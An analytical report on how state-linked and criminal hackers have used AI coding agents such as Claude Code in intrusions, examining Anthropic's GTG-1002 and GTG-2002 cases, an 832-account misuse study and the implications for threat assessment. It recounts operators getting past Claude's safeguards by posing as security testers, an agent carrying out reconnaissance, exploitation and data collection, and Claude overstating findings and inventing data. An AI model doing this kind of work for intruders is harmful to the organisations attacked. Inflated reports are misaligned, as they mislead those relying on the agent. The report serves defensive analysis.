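# State-linked hackers' use of AI coding agents, and what it means for assessing threats to banks and governments

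## Coding agents, state-linked hackers and the stages of an intrusion

State-linked hackers break into computer networks for a government, as employees, as contractors or under some looser arrangement. Governments have used them for decades, mostly to spy. Since 2025, some have used coding agents, which are AI products sold to programmers for writing and running software. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists a September 2025 campaign in which a group with likely links to China used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government bodies.

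Banks and ministries decide how to spend on defence partly by judging who might attack them and how capable those attackers are. For a long time, that judgement relied on the fact that few people could carry an intrusion through a well-defended network and that governments employed many of those who could.

### What a coding agent is

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Someone who asks it why a program crashes gets an explanation and perhaps a corrected line, which they then have to paste in and test. A coding agent can make and test the change itself because it connects the model to tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The code that gives the model its tools and memory and passes it from one task to the next is called a scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue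 a goal, which users often state in plain language, with much less human help.

Suppose an administrator asks an agent why the office file server has become slow. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a command, such as one that lists running programs. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input, and the model's next command depends on that output. This repeats for a handful of steps or several hundred, until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. On long jobs, the scaffold also saves notes to a file, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Some agents also split an operation into tasks, put them in order and act on the results, which engineers call orchestration.

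This loop can also serve an intrusion. An intruder inside a network needs to list machines, read configuration files, find out which accounts work, locate a database and copy records from it. System administrators routinely do all of that. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a built-in Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Support staff run it to repair a connection, and intruders run it to find out where they are in the network. An alarm at every use would produce more alerts than defenders could handle, so the paper suggests that keeping a record may be enough. Logging in with a valid account poses the same problem. The difference between the administrator and the intruder is permission, which is rarely visible in the step itself. Companies that sell models face this difficulty too, because a model that refused every request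 about security would, as Bengio and colleagues point out, hamper the people who defend networks.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents running on general-purpose models loosen three limits of classical hacking tools at once. A classical tool can take only the actions its maker fixed in advance, its effects stay within the targets and settings its operator chose, and only people with enough training can run it and interpret its output. Individual limits had loosened before. One popular toolkit, for instance, gave many more people ready-made attacks, but it still offered a curated set and left the choice of target to the operator. When all three limits loosen together, a tight limit in one place can no longer make up for a loose one elsewhere. This argument is conceptual, and evidence is needed to establish how far the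 need for training has really fallen.

### The stages of an intrusion

A foreign intelligence service might want to copy a ministry's staff database, which holds names, home addresses, postings abroad, salaries and next of kin.

Its hackers begin with reconnaissance, much of which they can do without touching the ministry's network. They read its website, job adverts that mention which software the IT department runs, and officials' social media profiles. Next they gain initial access to one machine inside the network, perhaps because a press officer opens an attachment that seems to come from a colleague, or because an old web server has missed its updates. That machine usually doesn't hold the data they want. The press officer's laptop, for example, has no staff records, so the hackers move from it to a shared drive, then to an administrator's account, until they reach the server that holds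 the database. Analysts call this lateral movement. In the collection stage, the hackers search the database, pick the records they want (perhaps those of officials posted to their own country) and gather them in one place. The last stage is exfiltration, in which they transfer the data to a computer they control outside the ministry.

The practice of dividing an intrusion into stages comes largely from the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose analysts published a seven-step "cyber kill chain" in 2011. *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), a Bank of England guide for banks, explains the model's appeal: intruders have to succeed at every step, whereas defenders need to stop them only once to send them back to the start. The guide also describes the model's limits. Real attackers return to earlier steps, and they sometimes work with an insider or split the work among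 several groups. The ministry's hackers, for example, might buy their initial access from a criminal instead of going through the press officer. The value of forcing intruders to start again also depends on how long that takes them. A team of people may need weeks, but software that can repeat its attempts unattended may need much less time.

### A shared vocabulary

Analysts who investigate the ministry's intrusion need a shared vocabulary, and they usually take it from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. As Strom and colleagues recount, it grew out of exercises in a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known hacking groups while another tried to detect them. The first version dates from 2013. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part covering corporate networks had grown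 to 227 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action and a technique is the way of carrying it out, in the terms of MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Getting hold of passwords is a tactic, for example, and extracting them from a machine's memory is one technique for it. Every stage in the ministry example is an ATT&CK tactic. The other ten, as MITRE lists them, include keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, staying hidden and "Impact", which means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. The catalogue puts the tactics in no fixed order, because attackers' aims change as they go. (Older reports mention a tactic called Defense Evasion, which MITRE split in April 2026 into Stealth and Defense Impairment.)

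MITRE draws mainly on published reports, so its catalogue includes few of the intrusions that victims keep quiet. Many groups also share techniques, so Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a culprit from techniques alone. MITRE's entry for the September 2025 campaign lists the group's access to Claude Code under "Obtain Capabilities", along with the free security-testing software the group obtained.

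### What governments want

Spying is the oldest motive and probably still the most common. The staff database could help a foreign intelligence service work out which diplomats are intelligence officers, who might be short of money and whose family it could reach. Tax offices, health services and police forces hold comparable records on whole populations. Bank records show who pays whom, which companies are in trouble and who does business with sanctioned countries.

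A hacker intent on sabotage may steal nothing. In its 2012 guide to risk assessment, the US standards agency NIST defines an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder, by its expertise, resources and aims. Those aims include getting into a position to disrupt an organisation's work later. Iranian state-affiliated hackers carried out this kind of disruption in July and September 2022, when they hit Albanian government networks with ransomware and data-wiping software and leaked sensitive information, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with ties to MITRE. Payment systems are an obvious target for sabotage, since an outage at a large bank affects everyone who relies on it.

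Money is a motive for hacking mainly among governments that sanctions have cut off from ordinary finance, above all North Korea. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer with taking part in the theft.

The early stages of an intrusion look much the same whatever the motive. Defenders who find someone on the press officer's laptop cannot yet know whether the intruders plan to copy the database or wipe it.

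### Threat intelligence and threat assessment

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, collected and interpreted so that defenders can act on it. Some of it is technical, such as indicators of compromise, which are file fingerprints, server addresses and other traces that show a known attacker was present. Some describes how a particular group operates, and some is written for the executives who set budgets. A threat assessment uses all of this to judge who could attack an organisation, how likely an attack is, and what harm it would cause.

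The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) advises departments to start with their own assets and assess both how much losing each one would harm the department and how much it would be worth to an attacker. The two values can differ a lot. A ministry could probably run for a week without its staff database, which a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get. The department then uses past incidents, security test results and the views of staff and outside experts to list the groups that might attack, and ranks them by motivation, capability and usual methods. The guide recommends naming specific groups rather than using broad labels such as "foreign intelligence services", and studying in detail only those with both the motive and the ability to attack.

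The essay *Cyber Intelligence Part 5* gives the classical test: a threat exists only where intent, capability and opportunity coincide. The attacker supplies the intent and capability, but an article in SecurityWeek stresses that opportunity comes largely from the defender, since organisations themselves put the vulnerable systems in place. By this test, a protester who hates a ministry but cannot get past its login page is not a threat, and neither is the well-equipped service of a country with no interest in that ministry.

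NIST uses similar factors to estimate risk. It divides likelihood into the chance that somebody starts an attack within a stated period and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. For human attackers, analysts judge likelihood from intent, capability and targeting (how far the attacker has singled out this organisation). Risk combines likelihood with impact. NIST prescribes no formula for combining them, but if the two parts of likelihood are treated as probabilities, they can be multiplied. A one-in-five chance of an attempt this year and a one-in-four chance that the attempt succeeds give a one-in-twenty chance of losing the database. If the attackers' chance of success doubles, so does the risk, even if nobody's intent changes.

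### Skill as the scarce ingredient

Intent is hard to observe, and opportunity shifts with every software update, so analysts relied heavily on capability to sort attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis from Anthropic (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), lists among the field's traditional assumptions the idea that technical sophistication measures how much risk an attacker poses.

The clearest version of that assumption is in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 study for the Pentagon. It ranks attackers in a pyramid of six tiers, with higher costs of entry and fewer attackers towards the top. Tier I attackers run malicious software that others wrote. Tier II attackers can build some of their own tools to exploit publicly known weaknesses. Tiers III and IV find weaknesses nobody has reported, and Tier IV differs mostly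 in scale, with large, well-organised teams that are either state or criminal. Tiers V and VI are the few states that can create weaknesses where none existed, by tampering with products before delivery or by using spies. The board's example is a Soviet operation between 1976 and 1984, in which sixteen doctored typewriters in US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad transmitted the typed text to a nearby listening post.

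Even before coding agents arrived, this pyramid was an unreliable basis for assuming that a skilled, sustained intrusion probably had a government behind it, or that an organisation of little interest to governments could plan only for cruder attackers. The Defense Science Board itself noted that states use the simplest methods that will work, partly to hide among lesser attackers, and that they sometimes work through outsiders, who gain better tools in the process. The Bank of England remarked that many attacks are called "advanced" merely because they get past a victim's traditional defences.

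Still, skilled operators were scarce in the middle tiers, where an intrusion took weeks of keyboard work that only so many people could do well. A coding agent does that kind of work, though it does not bribe a clerk or rebuild a typewriter. If agents undermine the old assumption, they should do so first around Tiers III and IV, where organised criminals and ordinary state teams already overlap.

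## How much of an intrusion an agent carries out

A coding agent can replace skilled operators only for the work it does itself. In the known cases, that work ranges from answering questions about radar to carrying out most of an intrusion, with a few human approvals along the way.

### Adviser, executor, orchestrator

Suppose the hackers who want the ministry's staff database have reached the press officer's laptop. If one of them asks a chatbot how ministries usually organise staff records, then searches the network by hand, the model is an adviser. It supplies text or code, and a person decides what to do with it. If the hacker tells a coding agent to list every machine the laptop can reach, reads the list, and tells the agent which machine to try, the agent is an executor. It acts on the victim's systems while a person picks each task. If the hacker tells the agent to find the staff database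 and leaves it to work alone, the agent is an orchestrator. It plans the work itself and may hand some tasks to further agents.

An agent's role in an intrusion is better judged by who chose each step than by speed, since an ordinary network scanner sends requests faster than any person but decides very little. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) draw almost the same distinction in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, which examines when a civilian hacker in wartime loses legal protection from attack. Their first hacker has a language model draft an attack script and launches it personally, their second approves every step an agent proposes, and their third configures and starts a group of agents, then leaves. They argue that existing law can handle the first two cases because a person still decides on each harmful act. In the third case, the software makes those decisions after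 the person has gone.

In many real operations, an agent works alone for some hours and then stops for approval, which places these operations between the second hacker and the third. The roles therefore describe individual decisions better than whole campaigns.

### Two earlier cases

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five state-linked groups that had been using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Two of the groups were Chinese, and the other three came from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft ties the Russian group, Forest Blizzard, to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which may relate to the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with basic scripts for handling files and selecting data.

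Here the model only gave advice, and people carried out any actions on victims' networks. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that GPT-4 added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what public tools without AI could already do. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. The companies could tell from chat records what the group asked, but not everything it did with the answers, so the benefit may have been somewhat larger than it looked.

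By the summer of 2025 that was no longer true of every case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal with no apparent link to a government, whom it calls GTG-2002 (the company gives GTG numbers to groups it has caught misusing its models). The criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected credentials inside the networks and extracted data. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands fell between $75,000 and $500,000.

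GTG-2002's agent was clearly an executor, but it also made some of an orchestrator's decisions. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods, and within those preferences it chose how to get into networks, which data to take and how to frame the threats. Anthropic's descriptions of the case changed. In August 2025 Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview with The Verge that OODA Loop quotes. In November, when the company had a more autonomous case for comparison, it wrote that humans had remained very much in the loop. Both statements can be true, because an agent can work at every stage while a person keeps directing it. But anyone who ranked cases by such phrases would have ranked GTG-2002 lower in November, even with no new facts about it.

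### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It published the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). This is the campaign in MITRE's catalogue, and Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group's roughly 30 targets in several countries included financial institutions, government agencies, large technology companies and chemical manufacturers.

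Anthropic says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out that the November report gave no reasons. Klein gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, which is weaker evidence. Klein kept other evidence private. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would pick a closely watched American model over a Chinese one, and suggested that they wanted somebody to notice. The state link is plausible, but outsiders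 cannot check most of the evidence for it.

The operators had built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to servers running security-testing software. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

In the first phase, a person chose a target and gave it to the agent. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. In the second phase, reconnaissance, the agent catalogued the systems of several targets at once and kept separate records for each. In the third, it looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code. It then stopped and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.

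Once inside, in the fourth phase, the agent gathered credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed what it had gathered and authorised access to especially sensitive systems. The agent had the most freedom in the fifth phase, collection. At one technology company it queried databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, and a person approved what would leave the network. The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the operation. The agent kept files on everything it had found and done, so that an operator could resume an interrupted job or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

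In a web summary under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. Between those points the agent fits the description of an orchestrator, since it broke work into tasks and gave them to sub-agents. The full report is less clear about who ran the campaign as a whole. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system, while the next describes it as carrying out technical actions inside a larger automated system, whose own logic tracks progress and moves the work from phase to phase. People wrote that logic, and Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took intensive human work. So some of what looks like an agent managing an intrusion was conventional automation that people had planned in advance.

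The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as scanners and password crackers, and put its own programming effort into connecting them.

Published counts of successful intrusions vary. Anthropic confirmed "a handful", or "a small number" in its summary, and The Record wrote "several". Some press reports put the figure at up to four, which appears in neither of Anthropic's documents. The hackers targeted at least 30 organisations, though the opening of CyberScoop's article describes them all as breached. If four is right, about 13 percent of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic counted only intrusions it could validate, so the true number may be higher.

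Anthropic's report mentions major technology corporations and government agencies as victims, and Guru and colleagues added critical infrastructure in June 2026. Anthropic lists financial institutions among the targets but has not said that any of them was breached. A bank that cites GTG-1002 in a threat assessment therefore has evidence that the group is interested in banks, but no evidence so far that it has succeeded against them.

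### Eighty to ninety percent of what

Anthropic's most quoted finding is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Its own investigators estimated this from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but they did not publish the unit they used to measure work. The published percentages also refer to three different totals. In the full report, the AI's share is of "tactical" work, and the human share is 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the web summary, the AI's share is of "the campaign".

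An agent's share of an intrusion depends heavily on whether we count requests or consequential decisions. An agent that sends thousands of requests between a few human approvals does nearly all of the work by the first measure, but people made many of the consequential decisions. They chose the targets, authorised the break-ins and decided what to take.

The estimate leaves out some of the work, whatever unit it uses. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it could not observe the time people spent planning, setting up servers or discussing results elsewhere. Building the framework can hardly count as "tactical" work, although Klein considers it the hardest part. The estimate also excludes the later teams' spying. A fair reading is that an agent did most of the hands-on work between approvals, once skilled people had built the system around it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's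 *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is more careful than Anthropic's own title.

Anthropic also treated the request rate as proof of autonomy. Its web summary first gave a peak of thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person could not type even at the lower rate, but a script could send requests that fast, so the rate does not show whether the AI or a person was making the decisions. The content of the work is better evidence, such as sorting stolen records by their value to an intelligence service, which a conventional scanner cannot do.

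### Hours against minutes

Anthropic published timings for two examples from the campaign. The first runs from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, and the second covers extracting a database.

| Example | Agent | Human | Ratio, shortest times | Ratio, longest times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 30 | 24 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 24 | 18 |

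The ratios assume that short agent runs had short reviews and long runs had long ones, which seems reasonable, though Anthropic does not say so. The ratio would be 6 if a one-hour run needed ten minutes of review, and 120 if a four-hour run needed two minutes.

If the agent works 18 to 30 times as long as people do, it accounts for roughly 95 to 97 percent of the combined time. Anthropic's estimate for the whole operation was lower, at 80 to 90 percent. If that estimate measures time, which it may not, the agent worked only 4 to 9 times as long as people did, and a four-hour run would have come with 27 to 60 minutes of human work rather than the ten in the table. Either the estimate uses some other unit, or people did a good deal of work besides the approvals in these two examples.

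The table probably leaves out time the operators spent checking the agent's work. Its minutes cover reading the agent's findings and approving the next move. Anthropic writes elsewhere that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, which they could hardly have done for four hours of output in ten minutes. If the checks took another half an hour, the ratio of agent time to human time for the four-hour run would drop from 24 to 6. If half of the agent's output was also useless, the run would have produced three minutes of useful agent work for each minute of human attention.

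The time an operator spends on each run determines how many targets they can handle. In an eight-hour day, one person could supervise 48 runs at ten minutes each but only 12 at forty minutes, which is still far more than anyone could manage by hand.

None of these ratios measures labour saved, because an hour of agent time does not equal a fixed number of human hours. An agent may spend four hours on a task that would take a specialist a week, or on one that a free scanner finishes in an hour. The closest to a direct estimate is Klein's remark to CyberScoop that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind that figure.

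### Invented findings

The operators had good reason to check Claude's work. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made data up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The company calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The damage depends on the kind of error. The first failed login reveals a false password, wasting some time and perhaps triggering an alert on the victim's side. But if the agent files a public document as a state secret, no error message appears, and the mistake can reach whoever reads the intelligence. Even rare errors add up in a long chain of tasks, because each step builds on the ones before. If every step is right 95 percent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of ten steps is entirely right only about 60 percent of the time.

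Klein described how the agent returned a list of what it had found and waited for a person to review it before testing. Anthropic presents such approval points as strategic supervision, but they also served as quality control, and the operators might have dropped some of them if the agent's output had been more reliable.

Attackers have since automated part of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one criminal group whose system retested its agents' findings before putting them in a report, and another group that told its agents to supply evidence for any weakness they reported. Automated checks can filter out a password that no longer works, but they are probably less useful for judging whether a document matters to a government.

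### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Critics complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations could have used indicators to search their own records and find out whether they too were victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it. Everyone else still could not look for the campaign or test Anthropic's account of it. The company has since changed its practice somewhat, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several new cases.

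According to SC Media, indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies normally support a disclosure of this size. Little of this is public for GTG-1002. MITRE's catalogue entry and the House committee's letters both draw on Anthropic's report, so neither independently confirms it. Some researchers called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). That seems unlikely, because Anthropic would have had to invent a case that it says it reported to the authorities and to victims, and then send a witness to a congressional hearing the following month. Exaggeration is easier to believe, and the corrected request rate is a small example of it.

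Critics also questioned the low number of breaches. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raised the possibility that more conventional methods, with more human involvement, would have succeeded more often. Murray suspects that invented results explain some of the failures. They may, but large companies and government agencies are hard to breach by any method, and there is no comparison group. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker whose attempts take little effort. Someone who spends under an hour of attention on each of 30 targets can tolerate 26 failures, as long as the failures don't expose the operation. In this case, sustained activity eventually exposed it.

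The 80 to 90 percent figure is the AI's share of the work, not its success rate, and an agent can do most of the work while getting a lot of it wrong. Dan Tentler, a security specialist whom Ars Technica interviewed, treated the figure as a success rate when he doubted that attackers could get a model to do what they want 90 percent of the time while everyone else struggles with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 had the same trouble.

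A stronger objection is that the techniques were not new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that defenders can already detect such off-the-shelf methods, and Ars Technica compared AI to hacking toolkits that have been around for decades. Guru and colleagues largely concede the point about techniques. In their study of 832 banned accounts, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts. They argue that the group stood out because its agent chained those techniques into a continuous operation and made decisions along the way. They also gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but that adds little evidence, because one of the score's three components is the model's contribution to the harm, so a heavily automated campaign scores high partly by design.

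Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done as well with standard tools. Anthropic's later publications don't settle this. A proper answer would require a comparison with similar operators attacking similar targets without an agent, and no such comparison exists outside laboratories.

The 2026 reports do add evidence that GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. Anthropic found the same operating model among every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone hacktivist, and some attackers used agent frameworks that anyone can download. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a single approach with small adjustments. Although the evidence still comes from one company's view of its own product, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather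 than typical ones, the September report makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 campaign as a stunt.

The newer cases also mix the three roles. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access without human involvement, but a person chose each target. In general, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in criminal cases they also handled turning the data into money. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it describes.

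## Which stages attackers hand to agents

Guru and colleagues studied 832 attackers' accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these attackers used Claude to make tools before an attack, and few used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The study is the best source on what ordinary attackers ask a model to do. GTG-1002 and the later cases are a poor guide to this because Anthropic published them for being notable.

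### The 832 accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues chose them from the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year because their records were detailed enough to analyse. The team summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to the version of MITRE ATT&CK then in use. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, counting sub-techniques, across all 14 tactics in that version.

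The study seems to record one observation for each technique an account used, however often the account used it, since there are about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 techniques. If so, someone who asked a single question about stealing passwords counts the same as someone whose agent stole them for a week. The study also treats each account as one attacker, although a group can hold several accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

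### Mostly tools made in advance

The most common activity was building or refining tools for an attack, which ATT&CK calls developing capabilities. Guru and colleagues found it in 574 accounts (69 percent), 560 of which were used to write malware. The next most common activities were disguising code so that security products don't recognise it (64.7 percent), taking data from a local computer (55.9 percent) and disabling or tampering with security software (about 55 percent).

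Of the accounts, 84.4 percent did something to evade defences. That share is high partly because the category was broad, with 64 techniques by the study's count. MITRE has since split the category, so later counts will not be directly comparable.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used the model for lateral movement. About 22.5 percent used it to gain higher permissions or to disrupt or destroy systems. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, disruption or destruction, and exfiltration together made up only 8.7 percent of observations.

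The study concludes that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an intrusion than in the later ones. One figure doesn't quite fit: more than half of the accounts were counted as taking local data, which is part of collection, a late stage. This is probably because people write password-stealing programs in advance, so anyone who has Claude write one may count under collection even if Claude never touches a victim's computer. The study clearly counts "process injection", an evasion technique that hides malicious code inside a legitimate program, in this way. It lists 30.3 percent of accounts under that technique because they had the model write such code.

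The more useful distinction is probably between making tools and working live inside a network. Lateral movement is mostly live work, since each step depends on the results of the last. We also can't tell from the figures whether an agent advised a person or carried out a step itself, because the same ATT&CK label covers code that a person ran later and a command that the agent ran.

### The drift towards live networks

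In the second half of the year, attackers shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Guru and colleagues report that account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist) rose by 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent, while capability development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent.

These changes are modest. The most common techniques stayed much the same, the median account still used 16 techniques, and the early stages still dominated. The risk ratings changed much more, with the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rising from 33 percent in the first half-year to 56 percent in the second. The meaning of that increase depends on how Anthropic calculates risk.

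### A risk score that adds

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components, which Guru and colleagues set out as follows:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the person intends harm, how skilled they are, what other intelligence exists about them and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model can enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and direct programming access score highest, because they can automate actions.
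- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs so that the others still count. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent ends up with attack code that could spread by itself, but intends no harm. In the other, someone clearly intends harm and has working malware, but there is no known victim. Multiplication would score both at zero. Addition makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first.

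The study acknowledges that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A bank therefore could not use it as a probability in the kind of risk calculation that NIST describes. The score also gives the same total to very different cases that a bank would want to tell apart. An account with 30 points for threat, 20 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 50, and so does one with 5, 20 and 25. The first might belong to a determined hacker who has not hit anyone yet, and the second to a careless amateur who has already caused damage.

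Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were probably medium, so the rise from 33 to 56 percent is less dramatic than it sounds. Verizon, the US telecoms company, used the first eleven months of the same data in its annual breach report, and Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that fewer than 1 percent of those 793 accounts were rated high or critical. The typical account scored below the medium threshold in the first half-year and above it in the second. If many accounts score close to that threshold, a small general increase would push a lot of them over it.

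Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A move from chat to Claude Code would have raised scores too, because the interface itself counts toward the score. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model in live operations. This is the most worrying explanation, and the shift in techniques suggests it accounts for at least part of the rise.

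### Skill, breadth and risk

An attacker's skill and the number of techniques they used were both only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.28 and 0.27), each accounting for 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. Guru and colleagues removed the skill points from the score before calculating the correlation for skill, because skill would otherwise have been partly correlated with itself. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

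In these correlations, skill fails to predict the rest of Anthropic's score, which covers things like intent, interface and potential harm. Skilled attackers might still succeed far more often than unskilled ones, and the study would not detect it. The skill grades are also uncertain because, according to Guru and colleagues, Claude assigned them from each person's prompts and use of tools. An amateur with a capable agent can leave a record that looks like an expert's, and errors of this kind generally weaken a correlation.

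Lateral movement was a better marker. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. But the score counts potential harm, and someone already inside a victim's network is closer to causing harm than someone writing code at home, so some of the gap comes from how the score is calculated.

The study also found no significant difference in risk between people who used only chat, only direct programming access or only agentic coding tools. This is surprising because the risk score includes extra points for the last two. Either the interface has very little effect on the score, or chat users scored more points on other factors.

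### Who is missing from the data

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers can do. This matters especially for state-linked hackers, whose employers can afford to run an open-weight model on their own servers. The study doesn't report state-linked hackers separately, so its percentages describe attackers on Claude in general.

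Choosing accounts for their detail may bias the results the other way. A long session with an agent leaves a much fuller record than a few chat questions, which may be one reason 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Occasional users are probably under-represented. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

The score's circularity is harder to fix. Anthropic uses its own model to grade the attackers' skill and its own classifiers and investigators to rate the harm, and it also assesses how much its product could contribute. An outside team could test the score by rating a sample of the same accounts without seeing Anthropic's results. The technique counts are less circular because MITRE defined the categories.

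### What other evidence shows

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors, but its figures on attackers' use of AI come from Anthropic's accounts. Its finding that the median attacker sought help with 15 techniques therefore repeats the result of Anthropic's study and does not independently confirm it.

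Verizon also counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique that attackers had sought AI help with for malware. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", according to a news agency story quoted by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026).

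The use of familiar techniques is only partly reassuring, because they can exploit flaws that nobody has reported. Breaking in through a public web server, for example, is among the oldest techniques, and it still works very well on an unreported flaw. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose agents searched security products and network equipment for such flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in its own lab. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of what it collected matched state intelligence priorities. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and Anthropic names no government sponsor, so the state link is plausible but not established.

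Verizon's conclusion may also be out of date. CGTN reports that Verizon itself warned of this, and that Verizon's data don't cover Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The cases in Anthropic's September report don't fill that gap, because Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models.

In Verizon's latest breach data, which do not depend on Anthropic, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, making this the most common way in. One would expect such a rise if AI helped attackers find and use flaws, but slower repairs could explain much of it without any AI. Defenders fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 percent, and the median time to fix one rose from 32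 days to 43.

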